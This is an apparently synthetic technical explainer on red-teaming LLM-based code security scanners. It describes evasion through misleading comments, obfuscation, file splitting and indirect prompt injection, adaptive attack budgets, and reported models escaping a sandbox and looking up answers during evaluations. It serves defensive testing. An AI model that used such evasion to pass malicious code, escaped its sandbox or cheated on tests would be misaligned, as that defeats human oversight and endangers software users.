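# Adversarial testing of LLM-based code security scanners

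## How LLM code scanners work and what counts as evading one

A code security scanner examines source code and reports whether it is dangerous. Older scanners mostly rely on static analysis, which checks code against rules or traces how data flows through it, without running it. An LLM-based scanner gives the code to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Depending on the product, the model checks for malicious code or for flaws that someone could exploit. Companies have adopted these tools partly because there is now too much code for people to read, and partly because fixed rules mostly catch tricks that someone has already written a rule for.

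Attackers can adapt to a scanner to get harmful code past it. Evasion means changing the scanner's input so that it passes code it would otherwise flag, while the code stays harmful. Deleting the harmful lines to get a clean verdict doesn't count, and neither does submitting code the scanner would have missed anyway.

### Where the scanners sit

Many scanners check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository, each with a title and description, that await approval. The software company Datadog runs its scanner, BewAIre, on its own pull requests, nearly 10,000 a week (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*). Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, which anyone can install, posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines. GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, has an AI Scan feature that checks every pull request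 for vulnerabilities in languages its rule-based scanner does not cover (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

Scanners also check code on package registries, the public sites that distribute bundles of reusable code for other programs to install. Since July 2026 npm, the main registry for JavaScript, has scanned new packages before anyone can install them. It then publishes the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). It is unknown whether a language model does any of that scanning, and OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* criticises npm for not disclosing what the scanner is. Outside companies scan the same packages, some of them with language models. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand,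 Adei and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are all affiliated with the security company Socket, describes an industry that increasingly relies on these models, often as the last stage after other kinds of check.

The third place is an automatic gate in the build pipeline, the series of programs that turns source code into running software. GitHub's package firewall, which Zorz describes, keeps npm packages from reaching a developer's laptop, a build or an AI coding agent if they are known malware, have a critical vulnerability or are too new. Rules like these can work without a language model, but a company can also connect an LLM-based scanner to this kind of gate, in which case nobody reads the scanner's verdict before it takes effect.

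### One file's path through a scanner

Most scanners follow roughly the same steps. Suppose someone has added a few lines to a file in a small package that formats dates. When the package runs, those lines read the developer's saved login token and send it to a stranger's server.

The scanner first selects which files to send to the model. Anthropic's reviewer looks only at the files a pull request changes, and its users can exclude whole directories. GitHub (2026) lets administrators exclude paths from its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review. Package scanners often keep only one type of file. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), for example, describes a test in which the models received only the Python scripts from each package. Harmful code is often in other files, which the model never receives. Guo, Liu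 and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, examined 6,420 malicious npm packages and found 1,362 with no malicious JavaScript in any file. The attack was entirely in install scripts, which are commands in the package's settings file that npm ran automatically during installation.

The scanner next has to fit the code into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can handle at once. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues put the usual limit between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, which must also cover the scanner's own instructions. If a file is too large, the scanner can split it, cut it short or skip it. Attackers can easily push a file over the limit, because obfuscation (rewriting code to make it hard for people to follow) also makes it longer. In one example from the same paper, a standard obfuscation tool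 turned a program of 6 tokens into one of 790.

Cutting or skipping a file can hide the theft completely. Splitting a file might put the line that reads the token in one piece and the line that sends it in another, and either line alone looks ordinary. Guo and colleagues saw how much the combination matters in an older machine-learning detector that doesn't use a language model. It detected 3.2% of packages that collected data and 79.3% of packages that collected data and also sent it out.

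The scanner then builds the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It contains the scanner's instructions, the code and often some context, such as the title and description of the pull request. Microsoft (2026) points out that outsiders write some of this material, and that the system nevertheless embeds it in the prompt and treats the model's answer as something to act on. This opens the way to indirect prompt injection: someone plants instructions in material the model will read, in the hope that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In our date package, the instructions could sit in a comment or in a piece of text that the program never uses. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.)

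Scanners are unusually exposed to prompt injection because the text they read may come from attackers. Anthropic warns that its reviewer is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. That limit is reasonable for a tool that looks for colleagues' honest mistakes, but it excludes pull requests from an attacker posing as a colleague. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack on a related system, in which attackers stole a publishing credential by planting instructions in the title of a bug report that an AI agent was sorting.

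The model may misclassify code even after reading it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe an obfuscated package that a scanner passed as "likely a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads". After their tool decoded the file, the same scanner with the same model flagged it for sending system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

How a scanner organises this reading can matter as much as the choice of model. Guo and colleagues compared two LLM-based scanners, SocketAI and IntelGuard, both running on GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from a published description, caught 44.41% of the malicious packages, and IntelGuard caught 93.82%. SocketAI prompts the model in three rounds, and the second round's instruction to challenge its earlier judgement led it to reverse correct detections. IntelGuard gives the model examples of known malware for comparison. Testing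 the model alone would have missed this difference, so tests need to cover the scanner as deployed.

The model's answer is text, so an ordinary program has to parse it to extract a verdict. Sometimes the model gives no verdict because it refuses to answer, rambles, or runs past a time limit (Anthropic's reviewer allows 20 minutes by default). The scanner must then either fail open, letting the code through, or fail closed, holding it back. If it fails closed, someone has to examine everything it holds back. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted as benign every file their scanners could not read, reasoning that checking them by hand would be impractical at npm's scale.

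Many scanners ask the model for a score and flag the code only above some threshold. The same team used 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues found that SocketAI's model tended to give cautious scores, so real malware fell below that threshold. Filters can have a similar effect. Anthropic's reviewer reduces noise by discarding whole categories of findings, including denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker knock a service offline. The model can therefore detect a problem that the scanner never reports.

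Finally, the verdict has to lead to action. A pull request comment has no effect if nobody reads it. GitHub's Copilot reviewer only leaves comments by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option to count its approval towards the number a repository requires. With that option on, fooling the model removes one of the human checks behind it. People can also let code through after the model has correctly flagged it. In April 2026 a GitHub engineer, quoted by OpenSourceMalware, wrote that a person confirmed each npm malware detection before the company acted, because wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

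### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

Malicious code is code that someone wrote to do harm, such as a wallpaper app that copies its user's saved passwords to a stranger. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone else do harm. For example, a booking site might show you another customer's reservation if you change a number in the web address, probably because the programmer forgot a check. The categories overlap when somebody plants a flaw on purpose, but the industry mostly handles them separately. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026), for instance, describes malware alerts that are distinct from alerts about CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

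Much of the research on fooling code-reading models concerns vulnerability detection. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 papers on AI for code and concluded that accuracy in this task often collapses under behaviour-preserving edits, which change the source code but not what the program does, such as renaming variables. This is relevant to malware detection because it uses similar models, and a model that misses a flaw after a variable is renamed may also miss code that steals data.

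Results on vulnerability benchmarks are only partial evidence about malware detection, though. A vulnerability is often something missing, such as the booking site's check, and the model has to work out how an outsider could exploit it, whatever the programmer intended. Malware has to do something, so the model can look for that action and the attacker can try to disguise it. The test material also differs. Wu and colleagues note that vulnerability benchmarks lean heavily towards C and C++, whereas the npm studies use whole JavaScript packages, including their settings. A large drop in performance on a vulnerability benchmark is a good reason to try the same edits on malware, but it isn't enough to predict how large the drop will be there.

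### Capability and intent

Even a correct analysis of what code does may not show whether it is malicious. Guo and colleagues distinguish capability, what a piece of code makes possible, from intent, the purpose it serves. Their example is a standard JavaScript call that runs a command on the computer. The call can look the same in a build script that uses it to assemble a program and in an intruder's code that uses it to take remote control of the machine.

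Two tools in the study, neither of them LLM-based, show the effects of requiring very little or very strong evidence before flagging a package. Packj, in its static mode, flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.69% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE requires much stronger evidence. For example, its rule for the theft of system data applies only when at least three different pieces of data flow to the same web destination. Its alarms were almost always correct, but it missed more than half of the malware.

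A language model can in principle do better by checking whether the behaviour fits the package. A date formatter has no reason to use login tokens, whereas a tool for publishing software might need them. But much of the evidence that could settle intent, including the package's description, comes from the publisher, who may be the attacker. npm (2026) faces this problem with what it calls dual-use content, such as tools for testing a network's defences, which can look just like malware to a scanner. It requires publishers of such packages to declare them and include a file explaining their legitimate use. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will file such a disclosure. npm does not automatically accept declared packages, and its staff may still review them.

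### Deceived, or never able to detect it

A scanner's verdict is a true positive if it flags harmful code, a false positive if it flags harmless code, a true negative if it passes harmless code, and a false negative if it passes harmful code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a false positive in which a model flagged a harmless package with over 5,000 weekly downloads only because the package contained other code in encoded form.

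A scanner's false negatives include both code that evaded it and code it couldn't have detected anyway, and a raw count of misses doesn't separate the two. When Guo and colleagues tested their version of SocketAI on 6,420 malicious packages, it missed 3,569. Only 19.7% of the packages, about 1,265, used any of the eight evasion techniques the team looked for. Even if SocketAI missed all of those, about 2,300 of its misses were packages in which the team found none of these techniques.

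To distinguish evasion from an ordinary miss, a tester has to run the scanner on the same harmful code with and without the disguise. If the scanner flags the plain version and passes the disguised one, the disguise worked. If it passes both, the test doesn't show whether the disguise can evade detection. A blind spot can lead to either result. Suppose a scanner reads only JavaScript files. If malware was always in an install script, the scanner could never have detected it, so the miss isn't evasion. But an attacker who moves malicious code from a JavaScript file to an install script has evaded the scanner, because it would have flagged the original.

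A scanner that reads one package at a time cannot catch some attacks. OpenSourceMalware gives the example of a package whose first version is clean, with harmful code added in an update weeks later, so scanning the first version more carefully would not help.

### Why refusal tests don't measure detection

AI developers routinely test whether their models refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a program that steals passwords. A good result does not show that the model would also make a good scanner, because a refusal test checks whether the model declines a request, while a detection test checks whether it gives the right verdict on finished code. Researchers treat these as separate tasks. For example, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on generating malicious code and work on detecting it under different headings.

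A model that readily writes malware on request may still be excellent at recognising it. Conversely, a model that refuses anything to do with malware would get a perfect score on the refusal test but be useless as a scanner, because it would decline to discuss the files it most needs to flag. If the scanner fails open, each of those refusals would let the code through.

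## Designing the test: the attacker, the comparison copies and repeated attempts

Any result from a scanner test depends on what the attacker knew and was allowed to do. A vendor might truthfully report that its scanner catches 95% of disguised malware when whoever disguised it had one try and had never heard of the product. Testers therefore write down, before the test, the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and may change, how many tries the attacker gets, and which properties the code must keep for a success to count.

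### Specifying the attacker

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classes evasion as an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system give wrong answers. Attacks that stop a system from working are a separate category, but they can also get harmful code approved if the scanner fails open. The simplest approach is to state the attacker's goal as an outcome, such as "the harmful pull request gets approved", and to record how each attack succeeded.

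The specification then lists what the attacker may change: the code, the comments, the pull request's description, or the way the code is spread across files. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that attackers who could revise the code in response to a reviewer's feedback succeeded more often than attackers who could change only the comments or description. I expect most teams to want each kind of change tested separately first, because a test that allows every kind at once can show that a scanner fails without showing what to fix.

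Vassilev and colleagues describe three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see its answers. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these, such as knowing which model a scanner uses but not its prompt. White-box tests are realistic for a scanner built on a model whose weights anyone can download. For other scanners, they show how bad the worst case could be.

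These levels are too coarse for some purposes. Someone who knows only the product's name and someone who knows nothing both count as black-box attackers, but the first can often use the name to get a copy to practise on. The specification should also state what the attacker sees after each try. A registry might block a package without explanation, whereas a pull request reviewer usually explains its objection, so the attacker learns what to change.

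Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when they assumed the attacker knew its full design.

For the date-formatting package from earlier, which steals a login token, a specification might look like this:

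- **Goal:** the scanner passes the package.
- **May change:** comments in one JavaScript file, and nothing else.
- **Knows:** the product's name, plus the verdict and explanation after each try.
- **Tries:** 25 per sample.
- **Must stay true:** the package still formats dates, still reads the token and still sends it away.

### Checking that the harm survived

The last item takes the most work, and a careless test would count broken malware as a successful evasion.

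Gong and colleagues' benchmark contains 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each with the vulnerable code, the developers' fix and a working exploit (a program that demonstrates the flaw). An attack succeeds only if the reviewer approves the change and the exploit works on the exact version the reviewer approved. An edit can break the exploit without removing the flaw, so an evaluator may adapt the exploit, but the adapted version must still fail against the developers' fix. This requirement stops the attacker from getting credit for introducing some other flaw. If nobody can confirm that the approved code is exploitable, the attack counts as a failure.

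A malware test can do something similar. The tester plants a fake login token on an isolated machine and checks whether the variant sends it to a program standing in for the stranger's server. If the token doesn't arrive, the variant is broken and the scanner's pass is correct.

The check matters even more when software generates the attacks, because the software optimises whatever the tester scores. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers scored highly by exploiting a language model's tendency to repeat text, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The team checked all its attacks by hand for such problems.

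### Four copies of each sample

Even when the code is still harmful after the attacker's changes, it may be unclear why the scanner passed it. In *Bypassing Claude Code*, Checkmarx, a security company that sells its own code scanners, put a reassuring comment in a dangerous file, and Anthropic's reviewer found no vulnerabilities. Checkmarx attributed this to the comment, but the reviewer's explanation also mentioned that the file was in a test directory and that the packages around it had names ending in "-simulated". Checkmarx doesn't report running the same file in the same place without the comment, so we can't tell how much the comment contributed.

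Four copies of each sample can separate most of these explanations:

- The **original copy** is the harmful sample, unchanged.
- The **neutral copy** is the harmful sample with an edit that should have no bearing on the verdict.
- The **evasive copy** is the harmful sample with an edit meant to hide the harm.
- The **harmless copy** is a harmless sample with the same evasive edit.

In our date package, the original copy contains the lines that read the token and send it away. The neutral copy adds a comment about the package's supported date formats above those lines. The evasive copy has a comment of the same length in the same place, but it describes the lines as collecting routine usage statistics. The harmless copy has the same comment as the evasive copy, but its lines send only the package's version number, so the comment is true.

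Comparing the original and neutral copies shows whether simply editing the file changes the scanner's verdict. Comparing the neutral and evasive copies isolates the effect of what the comment claims, since both files have gained a comment of the same size. The evasive and harmless copies have the same comment but their code does different things, so comparing them shows whether the scanner can still distinguish code that steals data from code that collects statistics.

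| Original | Neutral | Evasive | Harmless | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass | The comment's claim hid the theft |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Any added comment may be enough to change the verdict |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass | The scanner resisted this edit and still recognised harmless code |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | The scanner may distrust the comment, or flag anything that sends data |
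| Pass | Any | Any | Any | The scanner missed the plain version, so this sample can't show evasion |

Testers can resolve the ambiguity in the fourth row by running the scanner on the harmless package without the comment. If the scanner also flags that version, the comment wasn't the cause. Testers need this run anyway to measure the false-positive rate.

The harmless copy is easy to leave out, but without it a scanner can look robust just by flagging more of everything. Nasr and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tested PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter, with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard cut the success rate of their automated attack from 100% to 71%, but the share of legitimate tasks that the system completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

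The neutral edit has to resemble the evasive one in kind, size and position. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two copies could come from the length of a comment rather than its claim. The two edits also need similar effort behind them, since comparing a random edit with a software-optimised one also measures the effect of the optimisation. For attacks on pull requests, the neutral version needs a plain title and description. Gong and colleagues start every attack from such a version so that they can measure the effect of later changes.

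One set of four verdicts is weak evidence because a language model's verdict on the same file can change from one run to the next. Testers need many samples and several runs of each copy, and they should compare the copies sample by sample, not just by overall averages.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound

The simplest way to produce evasive copies is to apply a fixed set of edits, often taken from earlier research. Such a static test is easy to run and repeatable, and it's good for noticing when an update has made a scanner worse. But it covers only the attacks its designers thought of.

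Suppose a fixed set of edits gets 12 of 100 samples past a scanner. The best attacker who fits the specification could get at least those 12 through, by using the same edits, and might find edits that work on many of the others. The static result is therefore a lower bound on the scanner's weakness, provided the tester has confirmed that the 12 are still harmful. (It isn't a lower bound on what happens in practice, because many real attackers are lazy.)

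Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. By adapting its attacks to each defence, the team achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

None of the 12 is a code scanner, so those percentages don't measure how often malware would get past one. But four of the 12 are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, which is fairly close to a scanner's job. The team's automated search beat three of these filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

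Static tests can also fail to distinguish good defences from useless ones. When Nasr and colleagues used a standard fixed attack on the model GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 0% of the time, both with no added defence and with each of seven defences. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended ones. The fixed attack was too weak to show that some defences helped and others apparently did nothing.

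Even a large number of failed attacks doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail. The programmer Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent, they would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same sort.

Attackers with enough time and varied methods usually find an attack that works. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST helped analyse a public competition in which over 400 people tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injection. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

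### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker sees the scanner's response and tries again. Nasr and colleagues also require the attacker to tailor its strategy to the defence's design and put considerable resources into that strategy. A tool that tries the same generic tricks against every scanner would not meet their standard, even if it reacted to each response.

Code scanners give attackers a lot of information they can use to adapt their attacks. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that attackers got more vulnerable code past a scanner when they revised their misleading code comments in response to its explanations than when they left the comments unchanged.

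Both people and software are worth using as attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave both the same 29 scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favors the humans, because up to about 500 people worked on a scenario while the software had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the software.

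### Counting attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A scanner that stops 95% of single attempts would let at least one through about 40% of the time if the attacker has ten tries, and over 99% of the time if the attacker has a hundred.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan, whose strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but over 99% for a hundred. A likely reason is that some targets fail quickly while others rarely fail even after many attempts. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for larger numbers of attempts, because they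 can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

Repeating an attack can help the attacker even if nothing about it changes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks that used planted instructions to try to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A code scanner could partly prevent this by storing its first verdict on a file and reusing it whenever someone submits the same file again, so the attacker would have to change the file each time.

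Testers usually plot the share of samples that have got through against the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, recommends choosing the budgets before the test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering point afterwards. It also asks testers to report the results of individual attempts as well as the running total, and to explain what happens when an attack succeeds early. Near-identical attempts produce a different curve from varied ones, so the report should state how much the attempts differed. Gong and colleagues allow five rounds and count a round only when the attacker submits a revision whose vulnerability the evaluator has verified.

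The size of the attempt budget should depend on how the attacker can reach the scanner. A stranger who submits repeated suspicious pull requests will probably attract attention, so a handful of tries may be realistic. But if anyone can install the scanner, an attacker can rehearse privately as often as their resources allow and submit only the version that worked. Limiting submissions to the real scanner doesn't prevent this. Rehearsing on a different model may also work, since CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on less robust ones.

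An attack that works on the first try is more worrying than one that needs hundreds, yet an ordinary success rate counts them equally. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to a success the more queries it took. A single number makes attacks easier to rank, although a curve preserves more information. Another option is to measure how much money an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading models. Two of the models held, and the other two each broke for under $300.

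A curve of attack success over repeated attempts applies only to the set-up that produced it. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack's success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

### Held-out samples and new attacks

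To find out whether a kind of edit works in general, testers should develop it on some samples and measure it on others that they have held back. If they use the same samples for both, they may end up with tricks that work only on those samples. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute held back tasks in this way when they tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They designed attacks using a random subset of tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for, including a bank.

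Real attackers don't need a trick that generalises, because getting one package through may be enough. A test can therefore also let the attacker work on each sample separately and count how many eventually get through. This doesn't measure whether a trick generalises, so the two results belong in separate columns. The defenders need held-out samples too, because a perfect score means very little if they adjusted the scanner's prompt until it caught every sample in the test.

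Whenever the defenders change something, the attackers should get a new budget and a description of the change. Rerunning the old attacks is useful mainly for checking that earlier fixes work. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI attacked was significantly better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks, but testing only those attacks would have missed the 81% success rate of new ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained another model to find new attacks.

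Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, which helps explain why so many evaluations are weak. People who test their own defence also have a conflict of interest, so it seems sensible to involve someone who wants it to fail.

### Running the exercise safely

In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker and use code that looks and partly behaves like malware. The payload, the part that would do the damage, should therefore be harmless. Checkmarx's researchers used one that opened the computer's calculator. For a token thief, the fake token and stand-in server are enough, because the code still carries out a theft but nothing of value leaves the machine. Nothing in the sample should reveal that it's a test, though. If the destination is named "test-server", a scanner that passes the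 file may have correctly judged it harmless.

Samples belong on isolated machines that the testers can wipe afterwards, and never on a public registry, where a stranger could install them. Isolation is needed even if nobody plans to run the code, because some scanners are agents that run programs themselves. In one of Checkmarx's tests, Anthropic's reviewer treated code spread across several files as suspicious, wrote a test that put the pieces together and ran it after the user gave permission. In another, it ran a live database query to find out what a function did. A software sandbox on an ordinary work computer may not be enough protection. Anthropic has disclosed that during external testing its model Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low severity.

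The machines should have no network access, both to contain the samples and to keep the results valid. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe models that looked up answers during tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. A scanner with web access could look up a well-known malicious package by name and flag it without analyzing its code. Many scanners have to contact a model on the vendor's servers. For these, testers can allow only that connection. If a scanner normally searches the web, testers should test that ability separately.

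Scanners that act as agents should have as few permissions as possible during the test, with no real passwords, no access to live databases and no power to merge or publish code. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack agents to run code or steal data from the agents' environment. But removing a tool can change how the scanner reaches its verdict. If the deployed version runs code or queries a database, it's better to give the test version a disposable machine and a dummy database than to switch those abilities off.

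Each run should start in a fresh session, so that earlier copies of the same sample can't affect the verdict. If the test involves a conversation over several rounds, the scanner's input can include the public review history, as in Gong and colleagues' set-up. Testers should decide in advance how many runs each copy gets and record every result, including refusals and timeouts.

Testers also need to use one exact version of the model throughout and record it along with the prompt, settings and tools. Some vendors offer a model name that always points to the latest release. If that release changes partway through the test, the original and evasive copies may have gone to different models.

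Testers should also tell the vendor about the exercise. Nasr and colleagues explained the purpose and scope of their human study to every company whose models they used in it. For a commercial scanner, it makes sense to agree on the rules beforehand, report successful evasions privately and allow time for a fix before publishing details. The vendor needs the actual samples, but a public account can usually just describe the kind of edit and its effect on detection.

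A result can go out of date as soon as the model or prompt changes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or capabilities can change the result. Newer models aren't always better. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of resistance to known prompt injections, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. It also warns against comparing that score with the 31.5% success rate that Anthropic reported for an adaptive attacker, because OpenAI's test used a fixed set of attacks, while the attacks in Anthropic's test changed in response to the model. Testers should also keep these two kinds of result separate when they track a scanner over time. After each update, they should repeat the static test to see what has changed, and then let the adaptive attackers start again.

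## Scoring detection under evasion, false alarms and uncertainty

A test produces two verdicts on each harmful sample, one for the clean copy and one for the evasive copy, plus verdicts on a set of harmless samples. The tester can score these verdicts in several ways, and the choice can make the same scanner look strong or weak.

In a hypothetical test, a scanner flags 180 of 200 harmful samples in their original form. After one kind of evasion, it misses 57 of those 180 but flags 3 of the 20 it had missed before, for a total of 126.

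### Recall and attack success

Let *N* be the number of harmful samples, *D* the number flagged when clean, *L* the number lost to evasion and *G* the number gained.

| Measure | Formula | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | *D* / *N* | 180/200 = 90% |
| Recall under evasion | (*D* − *L* + *G*) / *N* | 126/200 = 63% |
| Conditional attack success rate | *L* / *D* | 57/180 = 31.7% |
| End-to-end recall drop | (*L* − *G*) / *N* | 54/200 = 27 percentage points |

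The conditional rate excludes the 20 samples that the scanner missed even without evasion, so it can make a weak scanner look good. Suppose a second scanner flags only 80 of the clean copies and misses the evasive versions of 8 of them. Its conditional attack success rate is 10%, less than a third of the first scanner's, but it catches only 72 evasive copies, while the first catches 126. The conditional rate should therefore be reported with clean recall.

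The recall drop depends slightly on whether the 3 gained samples are counted. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, ignore gains and define the drop as *L* / *N*, which here would be 28.5 points. This definition suits an attacker who can test code against the scanner first and disguise only what it flags. Subtracting the gains gives 27 points, which is the better measure for an attacker who disguises everything.

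### Combining several kinds of evasion

Real attackers can choose among disguises, so testers also need a combined score. Suppose the 57 losses came from a misleading comment. Renaming variables gets 40 samples past the scanner, including 15 that the comment didn't. Splitting the code across files gets 30 past, including 12 that neither of the other edits did. Then 57 + 15 + 12 = 84 samples evade the scanner in at least one way.

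Union success is the share of originally flagged samples that at least one attack gets past the scanner, here 84 of 180 (46.7%). Complete resistance, which Sun and colleagues introduced, is the share that none of the attacks gets past the scanner, here the remaining 96 (53.3%). The average success rate of the three attacks is 23.5%, which would understate the danger from an attacker who can try all three.

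A sample counts toward complete resistance only if it survives every attack on the list, so adding attacks can lower the score but never raise it. A fourth attack could remove samples from the 96 survivors, but it couldn't restore any of the 84 on which an earlier attack succeeded. A scanner with 53% complete resistance to three attacks may therefore be more robust than one with 60% resistance to two. Scores are comparable only between scanners tested against the same list, and each is an upper limit on what the scanner would score if more attacks were added.

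### False alarms when malware is rare

None of these measures penalises a scanner for flagging harmless code. A scanner that flagged everything would have perfect recall and perfect complete resistance. Two further measures deal with this:

- The **false-positive rate** is the number of harmless samples flagged divided by the number of harmless samples.
- **Precision** is the number of harmful samples flagged divided by the number of all samples flagged.

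People often confuse a low false-positive rate with high precision. If *R* is recall, *F* the false-positive rate and *π* the share of incoming code that is harmful, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose the invented scanner has a false-positive rate of 2%, and one package in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 packages, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90/2,088, or about 4.3%, so about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. If every attacker uses the evasive edit, the scanner catches 63 harmful packages instead of 90, and precision falls to about 3.1%. Reviewers would hardly notice the loss of almost a third of the detections, because most alarms were already false.

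A realistic test would assume that about one in 1,000 package releases is malicious. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) draws on interviews with one academic and two people from the group that maintains PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI was receiving about 20,000 releases a week, and its administrators were removing about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each. Confirming those 20 packages would use all of that time and leave none for false alarms.

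A 2% false-positive rate would add about 400 false alarms a week, or more than six and a half hours of work. Even at 0.1%, a scanner that caught all the malware would raise about as many false alarms as real ones. The maintainers' ideal was at most 0.001% for a scanner that checks packages after publication, and less for one that blocks them. They were willing to miss attacks in exchange, partly because hardly anyone downloads most malicious packages. The three existing tools the study tested flagged far more harmless packages than the maintainers wanted, between 15% and 97%, depending on the tool, the files it scanned and the kind of package.

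### What a stricter setting costs

For a scanner that scores code, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed malware. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff on live PyPI releases in *One Detector Fits All*. Their detector is a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, not an LLM, and it uses features such as how often a package calls sensitive functions. Over 37 days it scanned 91,949 releases, of which 216 were malicious.

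| Maximum false-positive rate | Malicious packages found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 96.30% | 27,478 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 196 | 90.74% | 9,152 | 2.10% |
| 1% | 180 | 83.33% | 781 | 18.73% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 42.59% | 81 | 53.18% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35.65% | 35 | 68.75% |

For PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues chose the 0.1% setting, which found 92 malicious packages with only 81 false alarms but missed 124 others. Lowering the setting from 1% to 0.1% removed 700 false alarms but also lost 88 detections.

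Maintainers have to review every alert because they can't tell which ones are false until they've reviewed them. The 173 alerts come to about 33 a week, which would take 33 minutes at a minute each. The estimate of about 15 minutes a week, which fits the maintainers' limit, covers only the false alarms. The 0.05% setting would take about 21 minutes, so it's the only one of the five settings that comes close to fitting the limit.

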